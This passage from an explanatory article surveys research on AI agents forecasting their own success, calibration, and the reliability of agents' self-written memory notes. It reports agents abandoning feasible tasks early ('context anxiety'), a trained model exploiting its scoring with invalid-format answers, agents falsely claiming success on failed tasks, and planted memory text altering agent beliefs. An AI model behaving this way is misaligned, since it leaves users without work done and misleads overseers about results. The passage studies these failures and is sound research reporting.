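Even so, these late warnings would have been useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also raised the most false alarms. These figures come from recorded runs, and asking for a forecast at every turn would itself use tokens. If wrongly abandoning a job would do serious damage, as with a half-moved customer database, the agent should ask the operations manager for more money before it gives up.

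Training greatly improved the yes-or-no judgement but improved the cost estimates less. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban. Its accuracy at judging whether it would finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from worked examples. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training with reinforcement learning (trial and error). Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, because the model either called everything impossible or exploited the scoring with answers in an invalid format.

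After training on the warehouse task, 78.5% of the model's predicted cost ranges were right. But models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36% of their score. This is some evidence that agents need learned self-knowledge, since training improved forecasts that had been poor even with an accurate count. However, the models mostly learned to estimate the cost of one kind of task, and an integrated self-model would have to carry over to new ones.

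### Wrapping up too early

Some agents make the opposite mistake and stop while they still have plenty of room. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the agents have feelings. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to a later account by fischerafael, *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition found that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks prematurely when it judged that it was near the end of its context window. The model gave precise estimates of how many tokens it had left, but they were consistently too low.

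Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding scaffold. Compaction wasn't enough to stop it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scaffold had to restart the model with an empty context window and a written handover. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the restarts.

An accurate counter should help if the mistake is about how much room is left, but a model may also overestimate how long the task is. Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. A puzzle with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks need 4,095. All the puzzles fitted comfortably within the models' limits, but in some attempts the models wrote that the task was too long for them. When asked afterwards how many tokens they had used, the models overestimated by about 24% in these attempts and underestimated by 19% in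 the others.

Attempts with such complaints were correct 15 percentage points less often, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. This doesn't prove the complaints caused the failures, since a model may also complain because an attempt is going badly. Giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of failures by the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 10.7% of failures by Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term.

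The researchers also trained a small open-weight model on correct solutions that contained no complaints. With five disks, the complaint rate fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With seven disks, the complaint rate fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the model mostly failed even when it continued working on the problem.

### What later models do with a warning

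In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a live display of how full their context window was, a warning when it was nearly full, and a tool for compacting their history. The models had to answer questions about US government finances from a large collection of documents. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by wrapping up and answering, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and carried on.

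GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most. With a 32,000-token window, it answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own history, compared with 21% when the scaffold compacted the history automatically. Opus 5.5 rarely used the tool and, when the window was small, did worse than it did with automatic compaction. Devoto and colleagues suspect that GPT-6.1 Sol had some relevant training, but they don't know how any of the models was trained.

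The prompt also included a sentence telling the models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. Without it, some of them compacted far too early, which the researchers also call context anxiety. In a window of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% full instead of about 84%. Opus 5.5, which almost never compacted with the instruction, did so at 16% without it. With windows of that size or larger, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, while the other two models showed no comparable change.

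## Can a written record of past results make an agent a better judge of what it can do?

By Tuesday the migration agent has written dozens of scripts, and the scaffold could easily keep a list of which ones worked. The list might help the agent judge its own abilities, which it must do to forecast how many tables it will finish by Wednesday. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a record of past results can make some agents less overconfident, so they take on fewer tasks they would fail. There is much less evidence that a record helps an agent tell which tasks it will fail.

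### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its forecasts match how often it succeeds. Of the tasks it gives a 70% chance, it should complete about 70%. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks it can do from tasks it can't. An agent that succeeds half the time and forecasts 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. An agent that forecasts 99% for every task it can do and 98% for every task it can't discriminates perfectly but is very badly calibrated.

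Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the agent gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and averages the gaps between forecast and success rate across the groups. An agent that forecasts 80% for every task and succeeds half the time has an error of 0.30. Either measure can improve without the other, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds of measure.

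Suppose a client offers an agent ten small programming contracts. Each pays $1 for correct code and costs the agent $1 for incorrect code. The agent can do five of them.

| Contract | Agent's forecast | Can it do the task? | Forecast minus 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes | 63% |
| B | 92% | Yes | 60% |
| C | 90% | No | 58% |
| D | 88% | Yes | 56% |
| E | 86% | Yes | 54% |
| F | 80% | No | 48% |
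| G | 78% | Yes | 46% |
| H | 75% | No | 43% |
| I | 72% | No | 40% |
| J | 64% | No | 32% |

A contract is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 50%. The agent's forecasts are all above 50%, so it accepts all ten contracts and earns $5 − $5 = $0. Its average forecast is 82%, which is 32 points above the actual success rate. If a record of similar jobs leads it to lower every forecast by 32 points, it accepts only A to E and earns $4 − $1 = $3. Its ranking of the contracts doesn't change. A feasible contract still has a higher forecast than an infeasible one in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC stays at 0.84.

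The same record would not help an agent that ranked the contracts at random, because accepting five at random earns $0 on average. The agent can learn from the record how selective to be, but it needs a ranking from another source. A record can still help without a ranking if most tasks are too hard. If only three of the ten contracts were feasible, accepting all ten would lose $4, and an agent that knew its success rate could decline them all.

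### Nine contracts in a row

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a larger version of this example. They first showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely the model was to solve each one, then separately had the models attempt the tasks. They switched off private reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its forecast. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

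The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, on the same $1 terms. For each contract, the model gave a forecast and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed the tests. The context window kept all of this, along with a running total of the model's profits. The tasks came from 271 feasible ones, which every model had solved, and 193 infeasible ones, which every model had failed. The researchers adjusted these sets for two models released later. The experiment had 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of feasible and infeasible tasks. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

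GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts as the results came in, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal share, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC. As in the example, most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. Several smaller models got worse at telling the tasks apart.

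The models also learned less about their success rate than their profits suggest. Although they had failed half the tasks in their histories, on average, they all still forecast success more than half the time. Barkan and colleagues found that each model mostly accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold, and that all of them were risk-averse, requiring better than even odds. A small drop in confidence could therefore push many contracts below the threshold. Sonnet 3.5 reached the right acceptance rate partly because its risk aversion offset forecasts that were still too high.

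This is fairly strong evidence that a record alone does little to help a model tell the tasks it can do from those it can't. The models had more information than a memory file would normally hold, including the code they had submitted. The tasks should also have been easier to tell apart than usual, since the researchers left out those that only some models could solve. However, a model never saw more than eight earlier contracts, and with private reasoning switched off it had little chance to look for patterns in its failures.

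The prompt also told the models that accepting a contract and then failing "indicates that you were overconfident". This instruction was there from the first contract, so it can't explain the later changes by itself, but a list of results without it might have had less effect. Like a memory file, the record also couldn't show whether the models could have completed the contracts they declined, so an agent that had become too cautious would see little evidence of its mistake.

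### Short summaries instead of transcripts

Nine contracts with all their code would not fit in a memory file like the one in Hermes, which holds 2,200 characters. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, tested a shorter record. They had four open-weight models play a game of two-choice questions, stating their confidence each time. A correct answer at 90% confidence earned 85 points, and a wrong one lost 85, or 232 in a harsher version. The researchers then tested the models on other questions, adding a short account of the game to the prompt. It gave the models' accuracy, average confidence and score, and whether they had been overconfident. In one sample, the final summary is about 100 characters long.

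The account improved calibration in all sixteen comparisons, which covered four models, two sets of questions and two versions of the game. Expected calibration error fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved in twelve comparisons and worsened in four, with changes ranging from −0.06 to +0.07.

The errors remained large. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, the smaller Llama model's error fell only from 0.62 to 0.54, even with the harsher game. One likely reason is that the record came from easier questions. The model got four of five two-choice questions right in the sample game, but only about 30% of the exam questions. A good record on small tables could likewise mislead a migration agent when it starts on the large ones.

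A record that separates results by kind of task could in principle improve discrimination too. If it shows that 19 of 20 copying scripts worked at the first attempt but only 6 of 10 date conversions did, the agent has a reason to expect trouble with a table full of dates. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied records of this kind. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answer questions from 20 academic subjects, 50 per session. Simulated users commented on the answers, sometimes wrongly or without a clear verdict. Afterwards the models estimated their accuracy in each subject.

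Fifteen of the 18 models made worse estimates after reading the session's history than with no history. GPT-5.5's average error rose only from 14 to 16 percentage points, but GLM-5's rose from 10 to 43. When given the correct percentages, all 18 models reported them without error. In a separate test with complete and correct results for 398 questions, GPT-5.5 was off by only about 1 point, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5. So the scaffold should check and count the results, just as it should calculate the remaining budget.

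Even a correct count may predict little if it covers too few tasks. In another test, Yin and colleagues used the first four questions in each subject to predict performance on the next four. Separate success rates for each subject beat a single overall average in only two of six set-ups. This is not surprising, because the typical error of a success rate measured on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the true rate. If p is 80%, the error is 20 points with four results and 4 points with a hundred. Forty tables would be enough to estimate the migration agent's overall success rate fairly well, but not its success rate for each of ten kinds of table.

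### Judging a long task from the inside

Agents might not need a record of earlier tasks if they could tell from their work so far whether they will succeed at the current one. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model had to estimate its chance of success.

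All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination. But they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they were failing, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. The reasoning models, which can think privately before each step, did no better than the others. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after submitting the work than after the first tool call.

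Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found an even larger gap on harder tasks. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one that wrote the code, inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. This second agent could read files but not run tests.

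| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Telling Gemini 3 Pro that it succeeds 22% of the time could correct its average forecast, but its forecasts would still be barely better than chance at separating the tasks it solves from those it fails (AUROC 0.51). For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the finished code. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but a plausible-looking solution may well have made the agent that saw the code more confident.

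Confidence fell as the work progressed, whereas it had risen for the Sonnet models. The average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% when a quarter of the steps were done to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop did not predict failure, since it was 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had the second agent look for signs of confusion in another agent's work, which may explain why it grew more doubtful. In both experiments, though, seeing more of the work often failed to improve the forecasts.

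Kaddour and colleagues also asked the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This made all three models less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by about 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failures, so the forecasts were no better at telling successes from failures. A simple statistical correction of the original forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. For the other two models, forecasts fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). These differences were not statistically significant, but looking for faults can reveal something new about the particular task, which a past success rate cannot.

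### Knowing when a tool is needed

An agent also judges its own abilities when it decides whether to use a tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this with 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 required outside tools, for example to get live data. Another 398, such as translations and summaries, required none, and the rest were mixed. The researchers asked 18 models which tools each task required, without letting them start it. In a separate run, the models did the tasks, and the researchers recorded which tools they used.

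| Model | Tasks that need tools: match between tools named and tools needed | Tasks that need none: model said so | Tasks that need none: model used none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 37% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Max | 99% | 13% | 19% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that asks for tools almost every time will rarely miss a task that needs one. Qwen3-Max recognised only 13% of the tasks it should have been able to do alone. GPT-5 recognised nearly all of them but still used tools on 41% of them. A written record might help Qwen3-Max by showing that it can translate without tools. It would probably change little for GPT-5, which already gave the right answer when asked but often didn't act on it.

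But using an unnecessary tool can sometimes help. On the tasks that needed no tools, the grading model passed 96% of Qwen3-Max's attempts and only 61% of GPT-5's. Tools take time and cost money, but an agent that uses one to double-check its work may do better than an agent that skips it because it correctly believes it could manage without.

Other evidence suggests that models have some useful sense of when they need help. *Search2Skill* (2026) reports that four Qwen3 models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. But this ability doesn't seem to grow steadily with model size. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) measured how well open models could separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was close to chance. Models with 7 to 72 billion parameters mostly had an AUROC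 of 0.73 to 0.83, with no clear rise as size increased.

### Putting the record into the weights

Developers can also use past results as training data, as Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* with a method called KnowSelf. They took situations from household and shopping tasks for which they knew the correct next action, and had a model choose an action. If its first choice was right, they labelled the situation as one where the model should act at once. If the first choice was wrong but the model corrected it when asked to think again, they labelled the situation as one where it should reflect. If the second choice was wrong too, they labelled the situation as one where it should get help from a small collection of written advice. They then trained the model to produce the right label for each situation as it worked.

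On the household tasks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.3% after this training and asked for advice on only 15% of its actions. It outscored two other trained agents that received advice at every action (75.4% and 77.6%) and the best trained agent that received none (78.4%). But the experiment measured success on the tasks, not how accurately the model judged its own abilities, and some of the gain may have come from learning to do the tasks.

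Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured forecasts directly. The agent, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, had to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a household task. After the attempt, each forecast c earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest when c = p, so the agent does best by stating the true chance. Most versions of the training added a term to keep the forecasts from bunching together or going to extremes.

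Before training, the agent's average forecast was 48%, although only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, which have fewer steps than failed ones. Training lowered the average forecast to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement was just learning the average success rate. A line in a memory file could state that rate, although the models in the contract experiment didn't fully adjust to theirs.

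Training also improved discrimination, raising AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. These gains are about as large as the best ones Fang and colleagues got from a written account, but more consistent, since AUROC rose in all four versions of the training. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though it made some progress on this in a second game.

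This is moderate evidence that training can improve an agent's ranking of tasks, which a written record often fails to do. It comes from a small model in simple text games, and the untrained agent had no written record, so the two methods weren't compared directly. A trained agent would also need new training if its abilities changed, for example if the developers gave it a better database client, whereas the scaffold could start a new count the same day.

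### Better rankings in writing

The ranking can also come from outside the agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a task, available before work begins, and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. This is well above the figures Kaddour and colleagues found for frontier models judging their own work, although their tasks were harder and the numbers aren't directly comparable. A scaffold could run such a predictor and put its forecast in the prompt. But the forecast would be the same for every attempt at a task, so the migration agent could not use it to detect that today's attempt is going wrong.

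Agents could also keep more informative records. A list of successes and failures doesn't show what the agent expected, so it can't reveal which expectations were wrong. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a memory system for data-analysis agents that stores both. Before testing a new approach, the agent writes down the score it expects, its reasons, and a result that would count against them. Afterwards it records

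error = actual score − predicted score

and revises what it believes in light of the result. The agent can't adjust its prediction after the fact, because the system fixes it before the test. If the migration agent kept such a record, it might notice that its forecasts were accurate for copying scripts and far too high for date conversions. It would then have a reason to lower some forecasts more than others, which could change its ranking.

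Either kind of record needs an outside check of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that among agents that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, involved the agent wrongly claiming success. If the migration agent recorded its own verdicts, it could log many of its failures as successes. The scaffold could instead compare the old and new tables after each script and record the result.

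## How reliable are the notes an agent writes to itself?

A scaffold can count finished tables and money spent, but it can't record why a copying script failed or what the agent meant to try next. The agent has to write that down itself. A later session reads these notes as fact, acts on them, and writes more notes that assume they are true. It doesn't remember writing the original notes, so it can't tell a careful finding from a hunch unless the notes include the evidence.

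Experiments from 2026 suggest that recent models usually do better with their own notes than without them. But a single false note can hinder an agent for the rest of a job, especially if the agent can explain away later evidence.

### Five ways for a note to mislead

| What goes wrong | In the migration | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is false from the start | The agent misreads a message and notes that the old server shuts down on Friday, when only the test server does | Rereading the message |
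| A guess becomes a fact | One copy fails at 3 p.m., and the agent notes that the new server drops connections in the afternoon | Trying again at 3 p.m. |
| The entry was true once | The new server had 200 GB free on Monday | Looking at the disk again |
| Nobody checked a claimed success | The agent notes that the customer table is done because the script ended without an error | Comparing the two tables |
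| There are too many entries | A warning about date formats is one of 300 notes, and the agent never opens it | Testing whether the agent finds it |

Rereading the log would not reveal that the claim about the afternoon is a guess, because the log does show a failure at 3 p.m. Saving more notes would not prevent any of the five problems and would make the last one worse.

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent that, because of an outdated memory entry, reported a vendor's approval as still pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent whose correct notes often didn't reach it. The agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its scaffold selected only six memory entries before each puzzle. The selection included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the memory contained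 it.

All five problems can arise by accident, but the cycle works just as well for text planted by someone else. Anyone who can write to the file can change what the agent believes about itself. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes some protection against this. Developers can make a shared memory read-only, and a log records which agent and session each memory came from.

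### Learning from database questions

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports several experiments on self-written notes. It defines memory as what the model has learned from experience, such as its tasks and interactions with users, and kept between sessions. This excludes weight changes, compaction, and anything that stays within one conversation. The promise about the billing table from Monday's conversation would count only once the agent had saved it to a file.

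Anthropic describes writing a note as a kind of prediction. An agent that saves a rule expects the same pattern to come up again, while one that saves a verified fact expects to want it in a later session without checking it again. The second prediction is the risky one if the fact can change.

One experiment used a task from Continual Learning Bench, a set of tests of whether agents learn from experience. Claude answered questions by querying a database. After each answer, it received the correct one and could write a note. Every question started a new session, and only the memory folder carried over. The best way to use a mistake was therefore to guess its cause, test the guess, and save a rule for later questions. The models differed in how much of this they did.

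| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Untested guesses, scattered over many files |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with some facts marked as checked and others as unconfirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings |
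| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

Memory raised Opus 5's average score from 0.564 to about 0.82, Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5.5's from 0.655 to 0.838. This is good evidence that notes help, because each model was compared with itself without memory. But the task also made notes easier to correct, because the agent learned the right answer after every question and soon saw evidence against any false rule it had written down. The migration agent isn't given right answers to check its notes against.

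Some of the differences came from reading rather than writing. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. (Lorica gives a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, presumably this one.)

More capable models needed less direction. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 gained a lot from memory when the prompt merely mentioned that they had a memory folder. Anthropic then tested the effect of adding specific rules, one at a time. When the rule was to record only failures, both models lost most of that gain.

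Anthropic concludes that strong models judge what is worth saving better than a fixed rule does. It may also simply be that successful queries are more useful to record than mistakes. A query that worked can often be used again, but a note about one mistake rules out very little because a query can go wrong in many ways. The fixed rule would have kept out many of the confirmed answers and tested rules that Opus 5 saved when it was free to choose.

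Recording only failures would be even worse for an agent's knowledge of its own abilities. If the migration agent's file lists four failed date conversions and no successes, the agent can't tell whether it failed four of five attempts or four of a hundred.

### Nine files against 413

Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, and earns up to eight badges. Each model had a memory folder it could read and edit. Anthropic's earlier article, *Agent Harness Design* (2026), similarly compared two other models, bringing the total to four cases.

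| Model | Steps played | Memory files | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14,000 | 31 | Second town |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 10,000 | 413 | One badge |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14,000 | 10 | Three badges |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 10,000 | 9, plus an overview file | Four badges |

When playing Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 mostly wrote down what other characters told it, and it made two nearly identical files about caterpillar Pokémon. Sonnet 3.7 made a separate file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met, spread over 225 folders. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort searching and tidying them.

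Fable 5 didn't record anything the game would show it anyway, such as its money and location. Its overview file held its current goal, plans for coming battles, and its own rules for using the memory. The other files held routes and tactics. Opus 4.6 also kept a file of lessons from its failures, including that the bag holds only 20 items. This is consistent with the database result, because Opus 4.6 was free to save other things too.

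In the migration, an agent following Fable 5's approach would save the reason for leaving the orders table until last, because that reason is recorded nowhere else. It would leave out the number of finished tables, which it can count on the new server.

Even a good set of notes can contain a guess. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 tried pausing between button presses and succeeded. It saved this as a rule to follow whenever more than three throws in a row fail. But catching a Pokémon is partly luck, so the eighth throw might well have worked anyway. Fable 5 did record that success in the note, so in a later session it could at least judge how weak the evidence is.

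The comparison doesn't show how much the notes mattered, because Fable 5 is a far more capable model than Sonnet 3.7. It would probably write better notes and also play better, even if the notes had no effect on its play. To measure the effect of the notes, researchers could give Sonnet 3.7 the notes that Fable 5 wrote, or have Fable 5 play without any.

Bad note-keeping did directly delay the game in one episode. At around step 10,000, Sonnet 3.7 started its fourth main memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and made no moves in the game. A test that keeps the model the same is a fairer measure of the benefit of notes than *Pokémon*. Anthropic found that a memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on a set of difficult search questions from 60.4% to 67.2%.

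### The wrong side of the mountain

*The components of agent memory* also follows one false note through a *Pokémon* run. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance, which the player can drop down but not climb back up, leads back to the road they came by. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark.

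The Center is on the western side, before the mountain. At some point Claude wrote that it was on the eastern side, and the error then spread.

1. On leaving the Center, Claude concluded that Mt. Moon was behind it and noted that it had finished with the mountain.
2. A few steps later it dropped down the ledge and was back on the earlier road.
3. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had simply walked too far west.

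Claude fell down the ledge three times. After the third fall it wrote that it should stop rather than go round in circles again, but an automatic reply told it to continue. Claude then went back to the previous town to heal and restock, and never reached Cerulean City. The falls gave Claude reason to doubt the note, but it explained them without changing the note.

Anthropic then tried to repair the memory folder through "dreaming". While the agent is not working, a model checks its notes against the logs of past sessions and corrects or reorganises the notes. Claude found that the recorded location didn't match the logs and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and then reached Cerulean City.

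SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had first released dreaming to developers as a research preview. Unlike compaction, dreaming can cover many sessions and several agents. According to Bronsdon, Anthropic and OpenAI both followed Hermes's example in adding it.

The *Pokémon* case is fairly convincing evidence that false notes were why Claude got stuck, since correcting them was enough to get it moving again. But we can't tell from a single case how many false notes dreaming would normally catch or how many new ones it would add.

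Dreaming also depends on what is in the logs. If Claude had misread the screen and the log contained only its misreading, the note and the log would have agreed. The migration agent's claim that the customer table is done could likewise pass a review, because the log correctly shows that the script ended without an error. The reviewer would have to query both servers to find out whether the rows match.

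Dreaming can also lose information. In another of Anthropic's tests, several agents preparing reference pages about a set of contracts wrote to one shared table and overwrote one another's entries, so a summary based on the pages covered only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then revised the instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by one agent and quoting the terms exactly. Lorica reports that the summary then covered all 57 facts. In a different task, the pages grew to 203 KB, while the ten documents they were meant to condense totaled 115 KB.

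The reference pages were more useful on a larger collection. Anthropic wrote 25 questions about roughly 350,000 files from a software company it had bought. Agents with only the pages met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. Agents that could only search the original files met 53%, and agents with both met 61%, so the pages worked best as a guide to the files.

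### When the facts change

Checking notes against old logs can also fail when a note was true at the time but is now out of date. For example, Monday's log confirms a note that the new server had 200 GB free, but the server may have less space now. To catch the error, the agent needs newer evidence and a way to let it override the old note.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of agent memory under changing conditions. In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and partway through, the right tool changed without any visible sign. In a second experiment, a user's preferences changed. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times. One kind of memory, called append-only, keeps every entry in use permanently. The researchers' own system, also called TEPA, withdraws entries that new evidence contradicts.

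| Memory | Success after the right tool changed | Success after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 83.7% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Append-only memory worked well while the facts stayed the same, but after they changed it was worse than having no memory. Letting new entries replace old ones didn't help with the tools (also 21.0%), because this version of the memory saved only successes. The old entry therefore stayed until the new tool had worked once, and an agent that keeps following the old entry will rarely try the new tool.

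TEPA files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the s times that later evidence supported it and the f times that evidence went against it. It estimates the entry's reliability as

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. That alone would be slow. An entry that had worked ten times would need 25 failures before TEPA dropped it, since 11 ÷ 37 is the first value below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes, as long as there are at least three. Withdrawn entries go to an archive, where people can still inspect them.

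The paper also gives a condition under which old notes do more harm than good:

chance of seeing the outdated entry × chance of following it > benefit from entries that are still right.

If an agent sees the outdated entry in 80% of tasks and follows it in half of those, the entry causes it to fail 40% of tasks. The rest of its memory would have to raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points to make up for this.

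The agents in these two experiments were fixed programs, not language models. The results show how much outdated notes harm an agent that relies on them, but not how much a language model would rely on them. A model might switch tools after one had failed three times.

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and asked it about facts that later statements had replaced. The model answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA. A memory that kept only the latest statement on each subject also reached 89.0%, so overwriting the old note is enough when someone tells the agent about a change. TEPA's additional mechanisms matter when the agent has to work out from its own failures that something has changed. TEPA didn't help much with questions that required combining several facts, where accuracy was only 4%.

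The migration agent could therefore record its promise under a fixed heading, such as "billing table: leave alone until", and replace the date when finance postpones the invoices. If it added a new line at the bottom of the file, the file would contain both dates. Bronsdon cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on gathering and retrieving memories than on correcting or discarding them.

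### How false notes add up

A small model shows why the rate of correction matters so much. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent writes ten notes per session and 5% of them are false, which adds half a false note per session on average. Suppose also that in each session the agent finds and corrects a tenth of the false notes already in the file. If the file holds E false notes now, the expected number after the next session is

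E + 0.5 − 0.1E.

The number stops growing when 0.1E = 0.5, at E = 5. With no correction, it grows by half a note per session without limit.

| Sessions | False notes with correction | False notes without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 25 |

After 50 sessions the file has 500 notes, of which 1% are false with correction and 5% without. This matters when a plan depends on many notes. If it relies on 20 picked at random, the chance that all are true is about 82% with correction (0.99²⁰) and 36% without (0.95²⁰).

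The model is too optimistic, partly because it treats false notes as independent, although the Mt. Moon error led to at least one more. If each false note produced another 0.05 per session, the stock would settle at 0.5 ÷ (0.1 − 0.05) = 10 instead of 5. At 0.1 or more, the stock would grow without limit, even if the agent kept correcting a tenth of it each session.

The model also leaves out true notes that become false. If the file holds a steady 100 true notes and 1% of them go out of date each session, that adds one false note per session to the original 0.5. The number of false notes then settles at 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15, even if errors don't spread. Most of those errors would come from changes in the world, not careless writing, which is a good reason to save only facts that are likely to last.

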